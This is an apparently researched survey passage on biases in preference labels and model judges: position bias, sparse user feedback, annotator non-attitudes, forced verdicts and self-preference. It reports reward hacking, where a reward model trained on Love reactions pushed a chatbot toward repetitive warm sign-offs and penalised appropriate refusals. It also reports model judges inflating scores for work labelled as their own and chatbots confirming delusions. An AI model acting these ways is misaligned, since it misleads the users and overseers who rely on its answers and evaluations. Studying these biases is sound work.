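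*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured position bias in people and in model judges. Evaluators listened to two replies from spoken dialogue systems and picked the better one. People chose the reply at the top of the screen 1.76 points less often than the one at the bottom, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the top reply 4.74 points more often, which was significant. GPT-4o Realtime and Qwen-Omni-Turbo leaned about 3 points in opposite directions, and neither result was significant.

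This is only weak evidence that Gemini is more biased than people. The 95% intervals for the gap overlap, running from −7.3 to +3.8 points for people and from +1.0 to +8.4 for Gemini. People and judges also may not have heard the same pairs.

### Position bias in model judges

Position bias was one of the first problems researchers noticed in model judges. Wang and colleagues cite figures of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a chatbot test judged by a model. A gap of 5.1 points among human annotators looks small by comparison, but the figures come from different sets of responses, and some may have been harder to tell apart.

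Later judges vary widely in their position bias. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, had eight open models repeat human comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies, with each pair shown in both orders. On average, the judges agreed with the human choice 63.0% of the time when the response people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. Some individual judges were much more biased. On summaries, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with people 27.5% of the time when the preferred summary came first and 93.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose the second summary regardless of content.

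The direction of position bias can change between tasks for the same model. Gemma 2 27B leaned towards the second response when it judged summaries, agreeing with people 57.0% of the time when their choice came first and 81.5% when it came second. When it judged which reply was less harmful, it leaned towards the first, with 74.0% agreement when people's choice came first and 63.9% when it came second. A correction for position that works on one task could therefore make the same judge worse on another.

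Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a benchmark with the responses in their original order, then again with every pair flipped. The benchmark, PPE-IFEval, tests whether a judge can identify which response followed precise instructions. RRM-7B, a small model trained to reason before it judges, scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, a difference of 46.2 points on the same pairs.

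RRM-7B's accuracy varied the most, by an average of 22.1 points over six benchmarks, while the other four judges in the comparison varied by 1.3 to 6.2. This test can miss position bias if a benchmark places the better response first in half its pairs. Flipping every pair still leaves the better response first in half of them, so even a heavily biased judge gets about the same score both times.

Testing an evaluator with replies in only one order can give a misleading accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tests a small network rather than a prompted judge. The network reads the internal states of a language model, Ouro, as Ouro processes two replies from HH-RLHF, and predicts which one a person preferred. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but every test pair had the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test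 in both orders, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, the network chose whichever reply came first in both orders.

The earlier version checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −.94. Even a correlation this strong can't rule out a constant bonus for the first reply, which would leave the correlation unchanged. Correlation also failed to show the severity of Sunkavalli's essay judges, because their penalty was constant.

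### Why the causes differ

Explanations of order effects in people are based on effort and memory. They predict, mostly correctly, that the effects are larger when a question is hard or a respondent is tired. A language model doesn't tire or stop reading at the first acceptable answer, and it can still access the whole first response when it reads the second. Its position bias needs a different explanation, and at least three are possible.

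If a prompt labels the first response A and the second B, a judge that favours the letter A will appear to favour the first position. Huang's study of moral questions measured label and position preferences separately and found both in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the two responses while leaving the labels in place measures both preferences together. To separate them, a researcher also has to swap the labels.

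Another possible explanation is the way models process a prompt. Most language models read from left to right, so a model can relate the second response to the first, but it processes the first before the second is available. He et al. propose that the second response has an advantage because it is closer to the closing request for a verdict, which would suggest that judge models handle long prompts poorly. They did not test this by moving the request, and it does not explain why Gemma leaned towards the first response on harmlessness.

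Training can create the bias too. Kirin tested the evaluator after each of its five passes through the training data:

| Training passes | Average bonus for the first reply | Accuracy with the preferred reply first | Accuracy after averaging both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.53 | 83.0% | 63.7% |
| 2 | +1.26 | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| 3 | +0.83 | 88.6% | 65.0% |
| 4 | −0.04 | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 63.0% | 65.3% |

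During training, the evaluator's bias towards the first reply grew, shrank and disappeared, while its ability to recognise the preferred reply barely changed. The order of the replies was shuffled throughout, so the labels did not favour the first position and the evaluator cannot have copied the bias from the annotators. The result comes from one training run of one small network, but it shows that shuffling the training data does not guarantee an unbiased evaluator at every stage of training.

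Shuffling may still help. Xu and colleagues trained a judge by reinforcement learning with shuffled responses, and it had the smallest average variation of the five, at 1.3 points. A related judge without that training stage varied by 2.5 points. The two judges differ in more than shuffling, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from shuffling.

### Why near ties suffer most

The Bradley–Terry formula with a position term shows when the order is likely to decide a verdict. Suppose one response is better by 0.2 on the formula's log-odds scale, and coming first is worth 0.6. The better response then wins with probability

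σ(0.2 + 0.6) ≈ 69% when it comes first, and σ(0.2 − 0.6) ≈ 40% when it comes second.

Without any position bias, it would win 55% of the time. The worse response is the likelier winner whenever it comes first, because the advantage of its place is larger than the difference in quality. With a wider gap in quality, the same advantage matters much less:

| Quality gap | No position bias | Better response first | Better response second | Difference made by order |
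|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 29.1 points |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 69.0% | 40.1% | 28.9 points |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 83.2% | 59.9% | 23.3 points |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 12.9 points |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 2.2 points |

(In the first row, neither response is better, so the columns follow one of two equal responses.)

HelpSteer2-Preference fits this pattern. Annotators called the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. This 3.7-point difference makes up most of the overall 5.1-point gap in favor of the second response.

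What counts is the gap that the judge perceives. Two responses can differ greatly in quality and still be a near tie for a judge that cannot tell. RRM-7B's results on the six benchmarks suggest as much:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, flipped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 77.7% | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 69.5% | 61.6% | 72.1% |
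| InfoBench | 68.2% | 62.3% | 74.2% |
| FollowBench | 65.5% | 53.8% | 64.7% |
| IFBench | 53.2% | 30.2% | 74.2% |
| PPE-IFEval | 51.0% | 29.6% | 75.8% |

Response order made a difference of 8 to 12 points on the four benchmarks where the judge did clearly better than guessing, and more than 40 points on the two where it did not. Part of this gap could come from the benchmarks, if some put the better response in the same position more consistently than others.

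A position term of 0.6 is large for people but small beside the worst judges. The same formula gives rough values for the results above, where a positive number favours the first response:

| Source of the choices | Approximate position term |
|---|---|
| People, HelpSteer2-Preference | −0.13 |
| People, MTalk-Bench | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MTalk-Bench | +0.09 |
| Eight open judges, average of three tasks | −0.14 |
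| Llama 70B, summaries | −1.8 |
| Kirin's evaluator after two passes | +2.2 |

These conversions treat all pairs in a dataset as equally hard, which tends to understate the bias. The HelpSteer2-Preference figure also assumes that uneven sampling had no effect. Even so, the extreme judges are more than ten times as biased as the people in either dataset.

### Randomising the order or judging twice

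The usual precaution is to randomise the order. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the better response then wins 54.6% of the time on average, close to the unbiased 55.0%. Without randomisation, position can be confounded with content. If one model's answers always come second and annotators favour the second answer, a reward model can learn to score that model's style more highly.

But randomising the order does not make an individual verdict more reliable. The judge still has either a 69% or a 40% chance of choosing the better response, depending on which order is drawn. For Kirin's evaluator after two passes, a random order would give 57.1% accuracy, against 64.7% when both orders count equally. A random order can also hide a judge's position bias. RRM-7B's 51.0% on PPE-IFEval is close to chance, even though it scores 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, a gap that guessing would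 not produce.

Judging each pair in both orders makes the problem visible. If the two verdicts are independent, the example has four possible outcomes:

| Winner in the two orders | Probability |
|---|---|
| The better response both times | 27.7% |
| The worse response both times | 18.6% |
| Whichever response came first | 41.3% |
| Whichever response came second | 12.4% |

The winner changes in about 54% of cases, but two independent verdicts on a pair this close would disagree about 50% of the time even if order had no effect. The evidence of position bias is in the last two rows, where two wins for first place are 3.3 times as common as two wins for second place. The position term, 0.6, is half the natural logarithm of that ratio. The ratio is the same for any quality gap, so a developer can estimate the bias by counting these two outcomes over a whole dataset, without knowing which responses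 are better.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures how often verdicts on close pairs change. Two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority, and its separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, depending on the judge. Yagubyan treats the reversals as random variation, but the study also randomised the order of the answers, so position may account for some of them. The study also reports that one judge favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, but this is hard to interpret because it counts answer A as the first one throughout, which is inconsistent with a random order.

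A verdict deserves more trust if it stays the same when the two replies are shown in the opposite order. Kirin's figures imply that the evaluator chose the same reply in both orders in only about 24% of pairs, but agreed with the human choice in about 79% of those pairs.

Developers can discard the remaining pairs or count them as ties. When Xu and colleagues used their judge to build a set of preference labels, they kept only the pairs with the same winner in both orders. When they used it to reward a model during training, each order contributed half the reward, so a split verdict counted as a tie. Discarding pairs gives cleaner labels but removes mostly close pairs, so a reward model has fewer chances to learn fine distinctions. In the example, it would remove 54% of the pairs with a quality gap of 0.2 and 24% of those with a gap of 2.0.

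Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, which matters more when the judges are people than when they are models. A person who sees the same pair again may also remember their first judgment and repeat it. If several annotators already judge each pair, a developer can show each order to half of them at no extra cost.

Scoring each response in its own prompt avoids order effects. In a study by He and colleagues, separate scores from 1 to 10 agreed with human choices more often than direct comparisons did, even when the comparisons were averaged over both orders. For Qwen2 72B on summaries, agreement was 75.0% with separate scores and 71.4% with comparisons. However, scoring responses separately brings back the ceiling effect.

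## Missing answers and forced answers

Many people who receive a survey never answer it. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when they would have answered differently from the people who did reply:

bias = (share silent) × (mean of those who answer − mean of the silent)

Suppose a hospital surveys all its patients and 25% reply. Of those who reply, 90% are satisfied, but only 70% of those who don't reply are. The hospital measures 90% satisfaction, but the true rate is 75% (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70%). The 15-point error equals the share of patients who didn't reply multiplied by the difference between the two groups (0.75 × 20 points). If half the patients had replied and the groups still differed by 20 points, the error would be 10 points. If the groups did not differ, there would be no error at any response rate.

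The hospital can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know what the silent patients think. Judging by the replies alone, true satisfaction could be as low as 22.5% (if every silent patient is unhappy) or as high as 97.5% (if every one is happy).

Missing answers can bias average ratings in either direction. Goos and Salomons (2017) analysed evaluations of more than 3,000 courses at a large European university and concluded that the average scores were too high. Most of the bias came from student characteristics missing from the data, so adjusting for known ones, such as grades, did not remove it. Ratings of AI systems can instead be too low.

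### Who rates a chatbot's answers

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response, and hardly anyone uses them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. Their sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations with it over nine weeks. The users rated about 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations contained any rating. No comparable figure is public for ChatGPT or Claude.

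With 99.4% of turns unrated, the first factor in the formula is almost 1, so the error is nearly the whole difference between rated and unrated turns.

The same developers expressed their feelings more often in what they typed next. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. People who need a better answer have a reason to complain, while satisfied people can leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) explains a similar result this way, having found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. Unhappy users may also leave for good, and then they stop rating the product. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were less likely to use Google's assistant later, though the correlation was weak (.15).

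Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe a deployed system for which user ratings suggested 34% satisfactory responses, while their estimate of the true figure was 83%. The estimate comes from their own earlier publication. The size of the gap is plausible if unhappy users click much more readily. For any product,

odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = true odds of satisfaction × (r₊ / r₋),

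where r₊ is the share of satisfied users who leave a rating and r₋ is the share of dissatisfied users who do. The true odds at 83% are 4.9 to 1, and the odds at 34% are about 0.5 to 1. Dissatisfied users would therefore have to be about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating.

The ratings alone are not enough to confirm this. In the example below, two very different products each have 10,000 conversations and receive the same feedback.

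| Truly satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.41% | 3.88% | 34 | 66 |
| 34% | 1% | 1% | 34 | 66 |

Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem in a simulation. They treated GPT-4's quality scores in a public dataset as the truth, simulated users who rated selectively, and tried to recover the true average. Their estimates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points without outside information about how readily people click, and by 4 to 13 points with rough prior knowledge of it. They write that a company can get this knowledge from its own feedback channel, but the channel looks the same in both rows of the table, so the company also needs some evidence about the users who stay silent.

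One way to get feedback is to ask for it directly. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which participants were told to rate each completed analysis by an AI agent, and reports 96 ratings for 111 conversations. That ratio is not an exact response rate, since one analysis could take several conversations, but it is far above 2%. Trial participants are also more willing to cooperate than ordinary users.

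A rating can also come too early. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for "disempowerment", such as those in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made personal decisions for the user. According to the news site The Decoder, these were thumbs-up ratings. The paper points out that someone who follows the AI's advice and later regrets it may never return to the conversation to say so. The thumbs-up then stays on record without the later opinion.

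### When silence becomes a training label

A company that trains on user reactions, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o rollback, has to decide how to interpret responses that users didn't rate.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled these messages 1 and messages without a reaction 0, and raised the share of Love reactions in the training data to 10%. The model learned to predict how likely a response was to receive a Love reaction.

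That probability combines two things:

P(reaction) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, if they like it)

Whether people give feedback on an answer depends on its quality, but also on the kind of conversation, and some kinds draw much more feedback than others. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a chat. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives copying as a similar example. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even when they enjoy it.

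Differences in reaction rates between topics do limited harm in training, because the developer usually compares several responses to the same prompt. If poems attract ten times as many hearts as tax advice, that alone doesn't favour one tax answer over another. The harm comes from features that make users react more often to some answers than others on the same topic. Suppose 80% of users like each of two tax answers, but one ends with a warm goodbye that makes them four times as likely to tap the heart. A model that predicts hearts accurately will give that answer four times the probability of getting one, even though users like both answers equally.

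Han and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the Love score more weight in training. Users gave 28% more Love reactions, but the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Strong optimisation could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom react with Love when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset these low scores.

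Paid annotators avoid most of this problem because they have to judge whatever the developer assigns them. But they may not resemble the product's users, which is why Meta wanted user reactions.

### Leaderboard voters and discarded pairs

People choose whether to visit a public leaderboard and whether to vote. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described Chatbot Arena in 2024, they expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models. Leaderboard rankings don't show how many visitors read two answers and left without voting.

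Missing answers do less harm in a comparison than in a single rating. If a visitor dislikes both answers and leaves, neither model loses a vote. The ranking changes only if voters and non-voters prefer different models. Suppose 20% of visitors vote, and 60% of them prefer model A, while 45% of the non-voters do. Model A wins on the leaderboard with 60%, but it would lose with 48% if every visitor voted.

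Developers also create missing answers by discarding collected labels. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes dropping pairs whose responses annotators had rated as similar, and HelpSteer2-Preference excluded near-tied pairs. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, current practice is also to filter out or down-weight pairs on which annotators disagree. They object that this removes the cases where the question is complex. The leading companies do not publish how many pairs they discard.

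Discarding close pairs reduces noise, since a label on two nearly equal responses contains little information, but it also discards the evidence that the responses were nearly equal. If annotators find a plain answer and a heavily formatted one equally good, that pair is evidence that formatting should earn no reward. A dataset that omits all such pairs and keeps the few in which formatting won will train the reward model to treat formatting only as an advantage. Disagreement is also informative. If 52% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a question about grief and 48% prefer a gentle one, the reward model should give the two similar scores. Without such pairs, its scores for these answers must be extrapolated from questions on which people agreed.

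Model judges rarely leave an answer missing. They do so only when they refuse or write something the developer's software can't read, as with the unusable judgments in Jain and colleagues' study. If a judge refuses mainly when a request is dangerous, the missing verdicts will be concentrated in safety data, where the developer needs them most.

### Opinions that people do not have

The opposite problem is that people with no opinion sometimes answer anyway. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Converse concluded that they had no opinion on these issues and were answering only because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

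Christopher Achen offered another explanation in 1975, arguing that vague questions would make even people with real opinions answer inconsistently. If a question about "government involvement" brings schools to mind one year and the army the next, the same person can honestly give two different answers.

An obvious remedy is to offer a "don't know" option. This changes the distribution of answers considerably, but researchers disagree about whether it helps. If the people who choose "don't know" have no opinion, the remaining answers are better. But in Krosnick's theory of satisficing, "don't know" is another shortcut, which lets people with an opinion avoid the work of forming an answer. The option would then replace false answers with missing ones, disproportionately from people who were tired or unmotivated.

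Preference labelling has the same trade-off. A tie button lets annotators with no preference say so instead of forcing them to choose, but it also lets careless annotators finish the batch quickly.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human ratings. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose these datasets because the same annotators had rated identical or similar items more than once, which is rare in preference data.

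Their first measure counted how often an annotator's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, this happened in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), but the rate for the typical annotator was 56.4%. Both figures can be right if a minority of annotators supplied many consistent pairs. In PluriHarms, it happened in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), but that figure overstates the inconsistency. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say that four of those pairs contained one prompt that should have scored as more harmful.

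They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one annotator had given clearly different scores to the same response to the same prompt. They sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | One annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no basis for a preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
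| Measurement artifact: a failure in doing the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, but the researchers selected the cases because their scores were inconsistent, so the percentage among all preference labels could be different.

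Ghafouri and colleagues also rely partly on the content to classify an inconsistency. They call it a constructed preference if the content gives any plausible basis for a preference, and a non-attitude if it doesn't. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definition.

Achen's objection applies here too. An annotator might give the reply to "Hello" a 100 because it has no faults, or a 50 because it is ordinary. PRISM participants also scored several models' replies to an opening message together, so the same greeting may have been scored alongside better replies on one occasion than on another. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 show that the number is unreliable, but the annotator might still reliably prefer this greeting to a rude one.

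PluriHarms tested whether wording changed the ratings. In three of its seven prompt pairs, the two prompts had the same meaning in different words. Among 281 cases in which one annotator rated both versions, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8%, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second version sounds more like ordinary engineering, which might mislead an annotator who knows nothing about reactors. Because it comes from only three pairs, the 16.7% figure is a rough guide to how much wording matters in general. In a small follow-up survey with other rewordings, about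 13% of annotators were inconsistent.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent PluriHarms annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, a bias that would not average out as random inconsistency mostly would. The less consistent half's ratings were 13.2 points out of 100 lower than the more consistent half's. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −.65. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

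For a developer training a model to refuse dangerous requests, this is a large change to result from a routine-looking data-cleaning decision. It is less clear which set of verdicts is better, because an annotator can be consistent without being accurate, for example by rating everything harmful. The scale may also produce part of the correlation. An annotator who puts most dangerous prompts near 100 has little room to vary (a ceiling effect), while one who uses the middle of the scale has more. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency can't account for the whole 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

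They also report evidence against the simpler explanation that the annotators weren't paying attention. Inconsistency persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, and it varied with wording and content. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted it, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

Attention checks detect carelessness rather than non-attitudes. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend hiding test items, or golden questions, that look like ordinary pairs but have a nearly certain answer. In their experiments, these items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the explicit instructions that surveys often use to catch careless respondents. But an annotator who chooses correctly when one response is obviously better may still have no opinion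 on the next pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect the most trouble with contested or unfamiliar questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. Training on an unstable preference can still be reasonable if, for example, the annotator would choose response A in 75% of contexts. But a single label looks the same whether it comes from a firm opinion, a weak one or none.

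### Judges that rarely call a tie

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, compared how people and a GPT-4 judge behave when neither response deserves to win. They tested 30 models in ten Indian languages, with 20 questions per language on health, finance and local culture. For each of 21,690 pairs of responses, evaluators could choose either response or a tie. Three native speakers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

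The judge chose ties less often than people did. When both responses contained hallucinations (invented or false content), the judge picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

Factors other than a reluctance to call ties could contribute to this gap. One false answer can be worse than another, and people chose a winner in more than half of these pairs. The method also favoured ties among people, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the three annotators gave three different answers, while GPT-4 had only one vote. The judge also often missed hallucinations when it scored responses individually, so it may have picked a winner because it treated one of the answers as true. That would be the same failure to spot mistakes that Jain and colleagues found in judges of programming feedback.

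A verdict of this kind resembles a non-attitude because it has no good basis. But Converse's respondents changed their answers from one interview to the next, whereas GPT-4 kept its verdict over 90% of the time when Watts and colleagues showed it the same pair in reverse order. That figure covers pairs of every kind, so the judge may have been less consistent on the hallucinated ones. If it was equally consistent, something in the responses was determining its verdicts. Watts and colleagues noticed that false content misled the judge more easily when a response presented it confidently. Length can also determine the verdict on such pairs, as it often did for the judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' data when a person had called a tie.

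Forced answers from a model judge may do more harm than forced answers from people. A judge that decides every doubtful pair by length or confidence adds a pattern that a reward model can learn, whereas a person with no opinion who clicks at random only adds noise.

### Changes in an annotator's state

Even an annotator with real opinions may judge differently at the end of a shift than at the start. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict from their calculations that annotators under stress will increasingly favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, mainly for prompts about topics such as loss or loneliness.

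Preference tasks may include prompts about abuse or self-harm, which could cause workers psychological strain. The same workers may also move between preference tasks and safety labelling, where they see worse material. Reports of such strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, so its effect on preference labels remains a hypothesis.

Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If annotators work in groups of n, and judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

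effective number of annotators = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where N is the actual number. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. The correlation is an illustrative value, since nobody has measured it for preference annotation. It doesn't make the average label more biased, but it makes the estimate much less precise than 1,000 independent opinions would be.

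Companies could test this hypothesis with records they may already have. It gains support if a person's choices drift during a session after a run of distressing prompts, but loses support if the drift disappears once the analysis accounts for changes in topic, model and instructions. Outsiders can look for shifts over time in public datasets with timestamps, but they usually can't tell which annotator gave a label or what that person had just read.

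## Self-preference and other biases without a close survey counterpart

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, beyond what their quality merits. Developers often use the same few strong models to produce responses and to grade them, so a judge may have written one of the responses it compares, which is rarely true of a human annotator. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, self-preference appeared in nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a response writer.

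### Separating favouritism from quality

A model that gives itself the top score may simply have written the best response. Comparing its score with a human score for the same response doesn't settle the matter, because judges also differ in severity. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make both comparisons at once with a regression:

judge's score = α + δ + β × S + γ × own + λ × family + η

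S is the average human score for the response, β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and δ measures how lenient the judge is in general. The indicator "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response, so γ is the judge's self-preference. The indicator "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, so λ is the judge's family bias. α is a shared constant, and η adjusts for the quality being rated, such as completeness.

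The human scores are essential. Take a judge with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, and set the other terms to zero:

| Quality of the judge's own response | Quality of another model's response | Judge's score for its own | Judge's score for the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Self-preference is 0.25 in every row, but someone who saw only the judge's scores would estimate almost none in the first row and about twice the true amount in the last.

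Nine models from 2023 and 2024 answered 596 prompts and then scored the answers, which three trained people also rated. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 for the strongest models, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 can change a ranking.

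The method depends on accurate human scores. If GPT-4o's answers were better than the raters noticed, an accurate high score from GPT-4o would count as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using scores from judges in other model families instead of human scores, and found the same pattern. A harder problem is that a judge may like some style more than people do and also write in that style. This would appear as self-preference in the regression, but whether it is self-preference depends partly on how the term is defined.

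Measured self-preference also depends on the reference. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the other judges' ratings. The self-ratings ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them. The lowest was from GPT-4o, which had favoured itself in the regression. The two results may not conflict, because the tasks and measures differed. The other judges may also have overrated GPT-4o, which would make a fair self-rating look low.

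### Why a judge might favour its own work

One explanation for self-preference is self-recognition. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more (cited in Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). This correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference, because a stronger model may be better both at recognising its text and at writing it.

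Text can be familiar to a model even if the model doesn't recognise it as its own. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it tends to assign a high probability to its own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argue that judges favour high-probability text whoever wrote it. This would also explain family bias if related models write alike.

A model can approve its own mistakes without preferring its own answers. If it gets a sum wrong when answering, it may get it wrong again when judging, and it would then approve the same mistake from anyone else. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about answer quality, which inflates the measurement on hard questions.

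Hiding the authors' names would not remove any of these effects, since all three operate on the text itself.

### Changing the label but not the work

Chae and colleagues separated the effect of a source label from the effect of the text. Ten models, most of them from 2026, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated the task 30 times. The models wrote no prose, so there was no writing style to recognise. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

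Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Average self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, and removed two judges that hardly varied their scores.

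That near-zero figure is an average over judges. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, it varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some judges may still favour their own selections while others mark them down. They also take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation. This evidence is weak because that explanation attributes self-preference to familiar wording, and the judges were reading sentences that someone else had written.

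In a second experiment, each judge saw selections it had previously scored about equally. The prompt labeled each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

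The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made practically no difference. All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" work more.

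The effect was less consistent on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, which favouritism alone would not do. Many comparisons hide the source of a response, so the label effect matters most when a developer tells a model that it is reviewing its own draft.

### Do people do the same?

Interviewers and managers tend to give higher ratings to people who resemble them (the similar-to-me effect), and employees often rate their own performance higher than their managers do. The label effect also has a human precedent. In Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970, researchers sorted schoolboys into groups on a trivial pretext, and the boys gave more money to anonymous members of their own group.

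Self-preference can arise when a model judges a comparison that includes its own response. A survey company would not let a hotel fill in its own guest questionnaires, so survey methods have little to offer against this problem. Human annotators may still favour a response that sounds like something they would have written, but they are not judging their own writing.

### Citations, majorities and a confident tone

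Some cues unrelated to authorship can change a verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests 12 such cues on 18 judges, including seven reward models. Each test takes pairs of responses with known human preferences, adds an irrelevant cue that should favour the worse response, and counts how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong.

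| Judge | References added | Confident tone | Stated majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 43.6% |
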